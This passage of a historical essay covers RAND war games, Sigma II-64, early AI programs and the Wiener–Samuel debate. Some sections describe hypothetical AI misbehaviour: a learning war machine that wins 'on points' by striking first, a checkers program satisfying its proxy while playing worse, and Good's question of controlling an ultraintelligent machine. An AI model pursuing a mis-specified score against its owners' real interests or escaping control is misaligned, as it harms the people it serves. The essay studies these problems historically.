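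RAND's defenders overstated their case when they replied that its analysts had used zero-sum models only for tactical problems, such as duels between aircraft. When Helmer put his question to Arrow in 1948, analysts there were already applying game theory, which at RAND then mostly meant zero-sum games, to relations with the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter, defending RAND in a 1991 remark that Emery quotes, called it "a vast exaggeration" to say that its scientists had used game theory to reach decisions affecting everyone's lives.

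Even so, RAND as a whole did not think in zero-sum terms, although people often claim it did. Flood and Dresher were testing the theory of non-zero-sum games there by January 1950, and one of their players was John Williams, who later wrote RAND's primer on game theory. In the mathematicians' Cold War Game, both superpowers could and did lose. Hitch told operations researchers in 1960 that there was nothing zero-sum about war. Game theory of any sort was also a small part of what RAND taught. *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) lists about 20 lectures in a course for Air Force audiences, and only Dresher's was about game theory.

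People could think of conflict as zero-sum without game theory. Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a former British minister writing a book on disarmament, told him he had not understood that a conflict could be anything else until he read *The Strategy of Conflict*. Strachey had known that enemies might share some interests, but had assumed these were separate from the conflict.

The critics' complaint is stronger against the habit of seeing the world as a contest with an opponent. Almost everyone at RAND did this, including Schelling when he wrote about deterrence and the social scientists when they set up a Soviet team. A person can see the world this way without believing that every Soviet loss is an American gain. The two ideas are often confused, but the first was much more widespread at RAND.

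### Kahn's ladder and Sigma II-64

If war is a kind of bargaining, a government needs ways to put pressure on an enemy without starting the war that both sides want to avoid. Herman Kahn, who had advised players in the last round of the social scientists' game and had since left RAND, arranged the options on a ladder in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. The lowest of its 44 rungs is an "ostensible crisis", in which the two sides only hint at serious trouble, and the highest is "spasm or insensate war", in which they fire everything they have. Nuclear weapons first go off on rung 15, "barely nuclear war". Kahn expected governments to hesitate before crossing any of the six thresholds that divide the ladder.

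Kahn meant his escalation ladder as a metaphor, and allowed that a government could skip rungs or climb down. He used it to show how many choices lie between giving in and destroying everything. He had once told Strategic Air Command officers that they didn't have war plans but "war-gasms". The ladder ranks moves by severity but has no payoffs, so a planner can't use it to estimate how much pain an enemy will accept before giving in. RAND was also using games to study escalation. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) draws on three of them to compare the growth of violence in games and in real crises.

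The Pentagon had already played out a contest of this kind in Sigma II-64, a game about Vietnam that its Joint War Games Agency staged from 8 to 17 September 1964, about a month after the Tonkin Gulf incident. By one account, RAND designed and umpired the game. The players included people who would help make the real decisions. The American side, called Blue, included the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, the head of the Central Intelligence Agency and General LeMay. Harry Rowen, formerly of RAND, played the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh on the Red side. Each side had one team to set policy and another to carry it out, and a group called Control supervised both sides.

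The game began on an imaginary 12 April 1965. In the scenario, the president had sent Marines to Vietnam that February and ordered a permanent base at Danang. (Marines actually landed there in March 1965.) Blue sent more troops, aircraft and ships, and bombed the North. Red avoided a direct fight, shelled American airfields and worked to undermine the South Vietnamese government. The umpires credited Blue with destroying every North Vietnamese target on the game's original list, but Red's soldiers kept moving south. Blue bombed harder, mined Haiphong harbour and wrecked the North's only machine tool plant. By the end, Blue was striking targets in China and planning landings in North Vietnam. Its players disagreed over whether to use nuclear weapons on China.

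The main conclusion was that bombers could destroy little that would force North Vietnam to stop, because its farming economy could largely support itself and other countries supplied its technology. Bombing would also stiffen its will to resist. The war would need so many American troops that the president would have to declare a national emergency, and public support would fall. LeMay drew a different lesson and called for a sudden, overwhelming attack on 96 targets over 16 days. President Johnson instead began a gradually increasing bombing campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, in March 1965, and it failed much as bombing had in the game.

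This was impressive foresight, but in the game the United States also attacked China and landed an army in North Vietnam, neither of which happened. The Pentagon played four or five such games a year, and people remember the ones that came true. The forecast about bombing came from the officials who played Red and the umpires who judged the results, so it reflected what well-informed Americans already suspected. The game is also not good evidence that players are reluctant to wage nuclear war, because Control had ruled out American nuclear weapons on the first day.

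Sigma II-64 exposed a weakness in the idea of escalating step by step. The method works if, at some step, the enemy would rather give in than suffer more. Rowen and his colleagues played an enemy who answered each step with one of his own, and the violence kept growing.

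## Goals in the first AI programs, 1950–1961

Allen Newell, who went on to write some of the first AI programs, belonged to a RAND group that built a full-scale copy of an air-defence station and had crews run it through imaginary Soviet raids. The group did this three years before RAND's social scientists first played their Cold War Game. It was a simulation rather than a war game, because nobody played the Soviet side. The experimenters worked out the bombers' paths in advance, and the crew's actions hardly changed them.

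As a graduate student in mathematics at Princeton in 1949–50, Newell worked on game theory with Oskar Morgenstern, according to AI Magazine's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992). He left after a year for RAND, where he wrote two reports on organizations in the axiomatic style then fashionable among game theorists. He then spent six weeks at the Munitions Board in Washington and saw how much such models differed from the way people managed military supplies. Simon (1997) recalled in *Allen Newell* that the visit left Newell somewhat disillusioned with axioms. He turned to experiments on small groups, but those didn't satisfy him either.

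### The station behind the billiard room

The psychologist John Kennedy suggested in August 1950 that RAND study how people and machines work together. *The Story of SDD* (Marzocco, 1956) dates the resulting Systems Research Laboratory to May 1951. Its staff that autumn were Newell and three psychologists, Kennedy, William Biel and Robert Chapman. In a room behind a Santa Monica billiard hall, they reproduced the Air Force's station at Tacoma, Washington. The crew watched radar screens, took telephone reports, plotted tracks on transparent boards and sent up fighters. They had to find a few hostile bombers among many ordinary flights.

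No equipment could produce convincing blips for the screens, so Newell had to find a substitute. He and Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer, used an IBM calculator controlled by punched cards to work out where every aircraft would be and print the positions as a map. Baum, in *The System Builders*, describes the maps as patterns of 1s and 8s on a continuous strip of paper, which moved forward every 30 seconds in a box lit from behind. An exercise with eight radars needed 1,600 maps for each 100 minutes. Preparing its 800 or so flights took 80,000 cards and 1,500 hours of calculation by hand and machine.

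The first crew, 28 college students, ran the station between February and June 1952. Three Air Force crews followed in 1953 and 1954. The last had 40 men and appears in a film that Chapman and Weiner discuss in *Cogwheel* (1955). The experimenters kept making the raids and the ordinary traffic harder to handle, and the crews kept up. The students defended effectively while doing their homework and playing word games. The Air Force crews took the raids very seriously, and some men had bad dreams about bombers getting through. During one attack an officer slipped off a platform and broke his leg, and the experimenters didn't find out for about ten minutes because the crew had carried on working as normal.

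Chapman (1957), in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory*, reported that the crews learned to handle several times their original load by working out which information mattered and taking shortcuts with the rest. He credited realistic practice and prompt reports of their results. But every crew had both, so the experiments can't separate the two effects. The experimenters were also part of what they were studying. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historian's conference abstract, describes RAND's psychologists struggling to distance themselves from a system that needed their constant intervention.

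Chapman's account of the crew's goal resembles Wiener's account of a torpedo's goal. The laboratory gave the crew a goal and told them how far short they had fallen, so that they would change their methods. Nobody calculated the best way to run the station. Chapman thought people could perform well in situations far more complicated than any that analysts could solve.

### From radar maps to symbols

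Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organizations at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, joined the laboratory as a consultant in 1952. He and Newell agreed within minutes that the way to understand an organization's decisions was to follow how its members handled information. On the radar maps, a calculator arranged digits such as 1 and 8 as parts of a picture of an aircraft, not as quantities to add up. This led Simon and Newell to think that a computer might be able to handle the symbols people use when they reason.

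Some of the laboratory's vocabulary also reappears in Newell's later work. Newell (1955), in *Description of the Air-Defense Experiments II*, wrote about constructing a "task environment", which became a central term in his 1972 book with Simon on problem solving. Chapman (1952), in *The Systems Research Laboratory and Its Program*, presented a general model of an organization called the Information Processing Center, and in 1956 Newell, Shaw and Simon named their programming language the Information Processing Language. This second link is weaker because it was Chapman, not Newell, who described the center.

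In the summer of 1954, while driving to watch an Air Force exercise, Newell and Simon talked at length about simulating human problem solving on a computer. Newell still expected to go on studying organizations, but he changed his mind at a RAND seminar given by Oliver Selfridge, a former student of Wiener's who worked at the Lincoln Laboratory, an air-defence laboratory run by MIT. Selfridge described a working program that learned to recognize letters and other patterns. Newell later called this his "conversion experience". Simon dates the seminar to September 1954, while AI Magazine dates it to a Friday in mid-November. The talk seems to have changed Newell's view of what was possible without changing his idea of what a goal was.

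Within months Newell had designed a program to learn chess. It would break its goals into subgoals, judge positions on several measures at once, and stop searching when it found a move that was good enough. He never built it, but he presented the design at a conference in March 1955. The commentator, Walter Pitts, said that the other speakers were imitating the nervous system, while Newell preferred to imitate "the hierarchy of final causes traditionally called the mind".

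### Satisficing

The idea of a good enough move came from Simon's work on choice. His paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a leading criticism of maximization, appeared in an economics journal in 1955. He wrote the first draft as a consultant to RAND, developed it at the Cowles Commission under a Navy contract, and finished it with a Ford Foundation grant. He credited much of it to discussions in the summer of 1952 with four colleagues, including Norman Dalkey of RAND. The military, which also funded much of the mathematics of maximizing, thus helped to pay for the paper.

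Simon argued that people seldom know all their options, or the odds of every result, and often can't measure the results on one scale. He proposed that they set an aspiration level, a result that would satisfy them, and take the first option that reaches it. In 1956 he called this satisficing. The level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

One of Simon's examples was a person selling a house. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between $100,000 and $140,000, waiting for each offer costs the seller $5,000, and she can't return to an offer she has refused. If her aspiration level is $120,000, half of all offers will reach it. On average she waits for two offers, sells for $130,000 and has $120,000 left after waiting costs.

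A maximizer would calculate the lowest price to accept, *r*. With prices in thousands of dollars, another offer beats *r* by an average of (140 − *r*)²/80, counting offers below *r* as no gain. She should set *r* so that this gain equals the cost of waiting:

(140 − *r*)²/80 = 5, which gives *r* = 120.

The two sellers behave identically, so nobody could tell from the sale which rule either had used. If a new service cuts the cost of waiting to $50 an offer, the equation gives *r* = 138, and the maximizer holds out for $138,000. The satisficer still sells at $120,000 if her aspiration level stays the same, though Simon wrote that it might rise as good offers became easier to find.

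Some economists argue that satisficing is only maximizing with the cost of search included. That can be true in this example, but the maximizer needed to know the range of offers and their odds, which a real seller usually doesn't. Working out how much calculation is worthwhile would also take calculation. Simon's seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, without calculating probabilities.

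Simon also allowed a separate aspiration level for each thing a person cares about. A planner comparing the invented bombers could ask for at least 150 planes to get through and at most 300 deaths. The 200 jets meet both conditions, and the planner never has to state how many planes a life is worth. But the planner still has to choose the levels, and that choice can be just as arbitrary. If several plans meet the levels, the choice among them depends on which one the planner looks at first.

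### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Newell moved to Pittsburgh in early 1955 to work with Simon, while RAND went on paying him. Shaw stayed in Santa Monica with RAND's computer, the Johnniac. They moved from chess to geometry and then to logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. They wrote the Logic Theorist, a program for finding proofs. Simon worked through its steps by hand in December 1955, and the program produced its first proof on the Johnniac on 9 August 1956.

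That proof was of a theorem numbered 2.01, which says that if a statement implies its own falsehood, it is false. Writing → for "implies", the theorem is (*p* → not-*p*) → not-*p*. A proof takes three steps:

1. Start from the axiom (*p* or *p*) → *p*.
2. Put not-*p* in place of *p*, which gives (not-*p* or not-*p*) → not-*p*.
3. In *Principia*, "*a* → *b*" is defined as "not-*a* or *b*", so rewrite "not-*p* or not-*p*" as "*p* → not-*p*". The result is the theorem.

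The program worked backwards from the theorem, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that it could turn into a match. When it found none, it could set a subgoal. To prove *B*, for example, it might look for a known theorem of the form *A* → *B* and then try to prove *A*. There were far too many subgoals to try them all, so it used rules of thumb to choose among them. It eventually proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. Its goal was like the sudoku program's, in that any valid proof would do, and it stopped at the first one it found.

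Newell and Simon then compared the program with people who talked aloud as they solved logic problems. In the summer of 1957, from the record of a single person, they extracted a method they called means-ends analysis. It became the basis of the General Problem Solver, which had three types of goal: to transform one situation into another, to reduce a difference between two situations, and to apply an operator, meaning an action that changes the situation. AI Magazine illustrates the method with a trip from an office in Pittsburgh to one in Menlo Park, California. Set out by type of goal, it goes roughly like this:

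1. *Transform* being in Pittsburgh into being in Menlo Park. The main difference is more than 2,000 miles.
2. *Reduce* that difference. The operator for long distances is flying.
3. *Apply* flying. This is impossible for now, because the traveller is not at an airport and has no ticket.
4. *Transform* being at the office into being at the airport. The difference is a few miles, and the operator for that is driving.
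5. Buy a ticket by the same method, fly, and deal with whatever distance is left.

Like a thermostat, the program compared the present situation with the goal and acted to reduce the difference. But it distinguished between kinds of difference, so it didn't need a common scale for comparing the miles left to travel with a missing ticket. Its goal also didn't require it to look for a better trip once it had found one that worked.

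When the program failed, it was typically because it got stuck in ever deeper subgoals with no way to return to the main problem. A programmer also had to supply the situations, operators and differences for each new task. *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, concludes that the techniques worked startlingly well on textbook logic but were disappointing elsewhere. A program of this sort can also do harm when its instructions leave something out. If nobody has told it that the traveller needs her savings, a plan that spends them all on a ticket still counts as a success. The program differs from a maximizer only in having no incentive to seek out such plans.

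### Programs that maximized a score

The best-known game programs took the other approach. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a design for a chess program in 1950. In principle chess needs no score, because every position is a win, a draw or a loss. Shannon imagined two players of unlimited intellect who look at the pieces and at once either agree to a draw or have one player resign. A computer can't search that far. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking three moves ahead for each side means examining about a billion lines of play, which would take more than 16 minutes at a microsecond each.

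Shannon proposed looking a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the positions reached. His formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracted half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. If White has one more bishop, two fewer pawns and five fewer legal moves than Black, the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. Shannon called the two smaller weights rough estimates and offered the formula only as an illustration.

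The program then chose its move by minimax. Suppose one move leads to a score of 5 or −3, depending on Black's reply, and another leads to 1 or 2. White should play the second, because Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. Shannon discussed game theory by name and cited von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, so there is written evidence of the link from game theory to game programs, whether or not anyone involved worked at RAND.

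Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned the weights in its formula for scoring positions. The formula, described in his 1959 paper, used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38. Suppose the formula gives the current position 2 points, but looking several moves ahead gives it 5. Samuel assumed that the second figure was more accurate, and the program shifted its weights toward the features that would have predicted it. In one version, a copy called Alpha adjusted its weights as it played against a copy called Beta, whose weights stayed fixed. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in eight to ten hours of machine time, a result that soon figured in his argument with Wiener.

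Samuel's program learned by making its early estimates agree with its later ones, which was not quite the same as learning to win. A formula that gave every position the same score would make the estimates agree perfectly. Samuel fixed the weight for being ahead in pieces to give the program what he called a sense of direction. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto point out in their textbook on reinforcement learning that the other weights could still cancel the fixed one. Samuel did find that the program sometimes got worse during long runs against itself, and he got it improving again by setting its largest weight to zero.

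Selfridge, whose talk had converted Newell, also favoured maximizing. In Pandemonium, a design for pattern recognition that he presented in 1958, simple units called demons each look for a feature and signal more strongly the more of it they find. The system adjusts each demon's weight by hill climbing, making small changes and keeping those that improve its performance. It can therefore settle on weights that no small change improves and miss better ones. Selfridge called his general maximization principle "hedony", from the Greek word for pleasure.

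### Two views of goals in one setting

Early AI therefore had no single idea of a goal. Newell, Shaw and Simon combined the two approaches in the chess program they finished in 1958. It looked ahead on the assumption that the opponent would make strong replies, but it accepted the first move whose value reached a set level. A program can thus treat a situation as a contest without looking for the best move, just as Dantzig's planners could look for the best plan when they had no opponent.

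There is good evidence that the RAND simulation contributed to the approach that didn't maximize, because Newell and Simon worked on both. The approach also had earlier sources, since Newell had already learned about rules of thumb for solving problems from the mathematician George Pólya at Stanford, and in the 1940s Simon had written about the limits of administrators' rationality. Working at RAND did not commit anyone to either view, as its mathematicians were meanwhile developing dynamic programming, a method for finding optimal solutions.

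Several historians nevertheless see the same interest in military and managerial control behind both. Paul Edwards, in *The Closed World* (1996), connects early computing and AI with a Cold War hope of managing the world as one enclosed system. Jonnie Penn's 2020 doctoral thesis relates Simon's work on AI to management science and operations research. Elkus (2015), in *The Importance of History in Technology and Security Policy Analysis*, traces the mechanization of strategic decisions to war games and credits air-defence research with a new view of how much information people can process.

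Plenty of evidence supports their view. Newell and Simon worked in a business school, and the Air Force asked RAND to install a training program at 150 radar stations, based on its air-defence experiments. In *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, Chapman, Kennedy, Newell and colleagues (1959) wanted to understand how organizations adapt "so that it can be used and controlled". But an interest in control can't explain why one program maximized and another satisficed, since it is supposed to lie behind both. It fits better with the fact that the air-defence crews, the Logic Theorist and Samuel's program could all change how they pursued a goal, but somebody else had chosen the goal. Even this is weak evidence of military influence, because the same is true of a household thermostat.

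## Wiener's war-game warning and its critics, 1950–1965

On 28 December 1948, two months after Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared, *Le Monde* ran a review in which Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican theologian with an interest in logic, imagined a machine for governing people. Pièces et main d’œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the review in full.

### Dubarle's governing machine

Dubarle thought a machine could predict human affairs, because anti-aircraft devices already predicted where a pilot would be. He thought it could also make good decisions, because engineers could conceive of a machine that played chess. He argued that government is a game in von Neumann's sense, though with many players and incomplete rules. A state with such a machine would be the shrewdest player in every part of the game. Without violence, it could leave everyone else a choice between quick ruin and cooperation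 with its plan.

The forecasting half of this argument was weak, since Wiener's own predictor never forecast more than a couple of seconds ahead. Dubarle saw a related problem in that people change the rules of politics as they play, and the Gallup poll had just failed to predict President Truman's election. He could think of only two ways to make such forecasts stable. Most people would have to be unaware of the game or willingly hand it over to a few leaders. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, finds that Dubarle soon retreated. By September 1950 Dubarle was assuring readers that the means for scientific government had barely begun to exist. In the early 1960s he took part in a Paris seminar on the mathematics of political and strategic problems.

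Wiener discussed the review in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He thought the governing machine was far too crude to take control by itself. He was more afraid that a few people would use it to control everyone else, or that leaders would govern as narrowly as a machine even if they didn't have one. He also discussed Shannon's suggestion that a chess machine might lead to one that evaluated military situations, and considered such a machine a real and near danger.

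### The argument of 1960

A decade later, Wiener had a working example in Samuel's checkers program. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article adapted from a December 1959 lecture in Chicago, Wiener (1960) used it to attack the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People who believed this assumed that a machine's owners could always step in and change its policy. A machine with fixed weights plays a rigid game, and an opponent can learn tricks that beat it. A machine that reviews its past games to find which weights go with winning stops losing to those tricks. Wiener reported that such machines clearly outplayed their programmer after 10 to 20 hours, rather longer than Samuel had said.

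Wiener denied that these machines worked by von Neumann's theory of games. The theory suits noughts and crosses, where a player can consider every possibility, but nobody has a complete theory of chess, war or business. He also doubted that it was wise to assume a perfect opponent. Nelson attacked boldly because he knew that the continental navies were inexperienced, and Napoleon exploited the rigidity of the Austrian general Wurmser. Both men studied what their enemies had done before.

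The raid on North and South can be used to test this advice. Suppose the defender has guarded North in nine of the last ten raids. The minimax attacker still averages 4/3. An attacker who trusts the record goes South every time and averages 1.8 if the habit continues, but gets nothing once the defender notices and guards South. Wiener knew about this difficulty. He wrote that a good player must also judge how much of the past still applies, and he thought it futile to look for a policy that was best at every level of judgment.

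Wiener also thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would need experience, but fighting enough nuclear wars to provide it would probably wipe out humanity. Weapons also change too quickly for old wars to be a guide. The machine would therefore have to train on a war game, as officers did. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything else, including national survival.

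Wiener gave no example of such rules, but the RAND mathematicians' Cold War Game can supply one. There, a first strike could kill 30% of a population and a reply 15%. Assume a single exchange in which anyone who is struck strikes back. The table gives the percentage of each population that survives, with the machine's own side first:

| | Enemy waits | Enemy strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine waits | 100, 100 | 70, 85 |
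| Machine strikes | 85, 70 | 70, 70 |

If the score is the machine's survivors minus the enemy's, striking earns 15 instead of 0 against an enemy who waits, and 0 instead of −15 against one who strikes. A machine that learns from this zero-sum score will learn to strike, even though starting a war against an enemy who waits kills 15% of its own people. If the score is only its own side's survivors, waiting earns 100 instead of 85 against an enemy who waits, and both choices earn 70 against one who strikes, so the machine has no reason to strike.

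Wiener expected people to notice too late that a machine should be stopped. He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they don't sense the position of their limbs. An off switch is similarly useless to someone who doesn't know in time to press it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, he wrote, could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The factory neither fights an enemy nor learns, so Wiener's general point doesn't depend on either.

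After discussing the factory, Wiener turned to "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that before starting a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to intervene, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". RAND's bomber study had already shown how a score can leave out something the study's customers care about, but it was classified and Wiener did not mention it.

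### Writing survival into the rules

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener explained why learning and games went together so easily. He said that a system learns if it adjusts how it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones so as to do better by some criterion of merit. In a game, that criterion is winning by the rules. War has no such rules, so the designer of a war game has to write them and may choose them for convenience.

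In the book, Wiener also asks whether a creator can play a serious game against his own creature, as God does with the Devil in the Book of Job. If God is all-powerful, there is no contest. But an inventor's powers are limited, and Samuel could lose at checkers to a program he had written.

When Wiener returned to the war game, he wrote that a machine set to win would pursue victory as its rules defined it, even if its own side were exterminated, unless those rules explicitly required survival. He had no evidence that either superpower planned to give such a machine control of its bombs, and none that ruled it out. Requiring survival is harder than it sounds. In the example above, a rule that 80% of the machine's own population must survive would still allow a first strike on an enemy who waits, because 85% would survive. Hitch had warned against patching a goal with such rules.

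### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, whose program Wiener had used as evidence, answered him in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives extracts from the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it appears to have, in his view, are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones it derives from them by the programmer's rules.

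Samuel's argument is stronger than the popular belief that Wiener attacked, because it allows for learning. Samuel granted that a program might change its own rules, or even design a better machine, but only after someone had instructed it how to proceed. In his view, every step leads back to a human instruction, however surprising the result. He concluded that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that people are as mechanical as machines.

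Samuel's own program supports much of this. He chose the features it could consider and how it learned. It never acquired a goal outside checkers, and more hours of play would not have given it one. But he could not have written down in advance the weights it found, and it used them to beat him. A machine can follow its instructions exactly and still surprise the person who wrote them, so both men were right up to this point.

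Wiener and Samuel disagree about the word "intentions". Samuel wanted his program to play checkers well, but he instructed it to make its early estimates agree with later ones, which it could do perfectly while playing terribly. He had time to step in when its play got worse, and its mistakes lost only games of checkers. A war machine that wins on points also does what its programmers told it to do. Samuel's claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true of that machine, but following its instructions does not make it safe for the country that owns it.

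Samuel had a stronger case against another part of the article, where Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, and wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. Unlike the checkers program, a slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him. Wiener had drawn this distinction himself in a 1952 paper, where he argued that the danger lay in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than in an independent will.

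Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quoted that line while commenting on the 1952 paper. He preferred the paper to Wiener's later work, which he thought showed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He wrote that those fears had proved largely unjustified because computers had done so much good. Those benefits are poor evidence about the war game, since a country can benefit from computers for decades without letting a learning machine decide when to fire its missiles.

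Newspaper coverage did not help Wiener make his case. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping about him headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil", which is closer to the view Samuel rejected than to the argument about scores. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener called the danger essentially "intellectual laziness" among people who don't understand what machines can and cannot do.

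### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good expected far more of machines than Wiener did, and wrote much less about their goals. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and declined to guess how its successors would work.

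I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but whether it would depends on how quickly improvement gets harder. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20. If each adds at least as much as the last, the gain has no limit.

I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. This proviso is nearly circular, because people would already need some control over the machine to rely on its advice. It also requires the machine to be both completely intelligent and completely subservient, which Wiener thought impossible.

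Good had spent most of his career in secret government work. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he joined the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in 1941 and became the main statistician under Alan Turing. He worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency from 1948 to 1959 and then for the Admiralty. From 1962 to 1964 he was a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research organization. In his acknowledgements, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he dates the first draft to April 1963 and thanks an IDA employee for typing it.

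But Good had been thinking about the subject before he went there. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1959 paper by Good, and MacTutor's *Irving John Good* quotes his recollection of discussing machine intelligence and automatic chess with Turing at Bletchley. Wartime codebreaking gave Good colleagues and computers that plausibly shaped the idea. His argument involves no enemy or war game, and he doesn't specify what the machine maximizes, so his defence career is not evidence that the argument came from military theories of conflict.

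Good began his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 note quoted in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

### What later writers quote

Writers on alignment often quote Wiener's sentence about purpose. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues opened their 2016 paper *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with it. They kept his condition that people cannot interfere with the machine but cut his explanation that its actions are too fast and irrevocable. They illustrated the problem with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and did not mention the war game.

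The 2016 paper leaves out the war game, but this doesn't distort Wiener's sentence. In his article, the sentence comes about a page after the war game and directly after the fairy tales, where Midas would fit in well. But the Midas story makes the error look like a careless wish. In Wiener's war game, even careful designers have to use a substitute for what they want, because nobody can train the machine on a real war. Leaving out the war game also removes the enemy, so the 2016 paper repeats Wiener's warning about the wrong objective without the contest in which he set it.

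The quotation is good evidence that Wiener's article reached alignment research, but not of RAND's influence, because Wiener had refused military work since the war and his article cites no RAND studies.

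## Vietnam's metrics and programs that played war games, 1961–1991

In 1961 Robert McNamara, previously the president of Ford, became Secretary of Defense and made Charles Hitch his comptroller. Hitch had warned RAND's analysts about badly chosen scores. Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, came to run the Pentagon's office of systems analysis. They introduced a budget that grouped weapons by purpose, so the Air Force's missiles and the Navy's missile submarines had to compete for the same money.

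From about 1956, RAND taught short courses on its methods to senior officers and officials. Quade and Boucher (1968) turned the 1965 course into a book, *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*. The book rated systems analysis above every alternative, but its chapter on pitfalls called measures of effectiveness "inevitably approximate" and warned against letting a model replace the decision-maker. By then, American officers in Vietnam were using measures with a worse fault, which was that the people who supplied the figures had a stake in them.

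### Body counts and hamlet ratings

The war had no front line whose movement could show who was winning. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) describes two American policies, each with its own reporting system. Attrition meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and pacification meant bringing the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control.

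The main measure of attrition was the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported after a fight. Suppose the enemy loses 1,000 soldiers a week and can replace 1,200. If units report 30% too many deaths, headquarters will conclude that the enemy is shrinking by 100 a week when it is actually growing by 200.

Units in Vietnam counted the people they killed, and their superiors judged them by the count. *Vietnam War body count controversy* quotes a study in which young officers described getting quotas and orders to recount until they had enough bodies. Their usual response was "Nobody out there believes the body count." In a poll of generals who had commanded in Vietnam, 61% said the count was "often inflated".

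A unit could also raise its count by killing people who weren't soldiers. In 1969, according to the journalist Deborah Nelson, Sergeant Roy Bumgarner killed two teenage duck-herders and an irrigator in a rice paddy. He had one of his men set off a grenade by their heads, put weapons around the bodies and reported three enemy dead, which matched the number of bodies an inspector would have found. Nelson was told that Bumgarner was then in a body-count competition. A court martial convicted him, fined him $582 and reduced his rank, and the Army later let him re-enlist.

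The national total may still have been about right, because many enemy soldiers died where nobody could count them. But if so, the errors cancelled out by luck, and a general couldn't use the figures to tell which battalion's methods worked.

An article in War on the Rocks, drawing on the historian Gregory Daddis, defends the headquarters of General William Westmoreland, the American commander, on the grounds that he knew the limits of the body count and used many other measures, and that the worst distortions arose in the field. This is a fair defence of Westmoreland's judgment but a weaker defence of the system he ran, because a captain who thinks his promotion depends on kills will report kills, whatever the general privately thinks of the figure.

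In 1967, the Pentagon began using the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure pacification. According to notes from a talk published by Constant, an arts organization in Brussels, the system relied on an 18-question questionnaire and monthly visits to hamlets, and IBM machines processed the answers for Washington. American advisers graded the hamlets they were supposed to be improving, from A for the most secure down to E, with V for those under communist control.

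Better arithmetic could not correct for advisers' overly hopeful reports. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)* lists a program called Bayesian Score among the system's software. Bayesian scoring uses each answer to revise the probability that a hamlet is secure. As an invented example, suppose half of all hamlets are secure, and local officials dare to sleep at home in 80% of the secure hamlets and 20% of the others. An adviser's report that officials sleep at home then raises the probability from 50% to 80%. But if hopeful advisers report this for half of the insecure hamlets, the true probability is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%, and the program will still calculate 80%.

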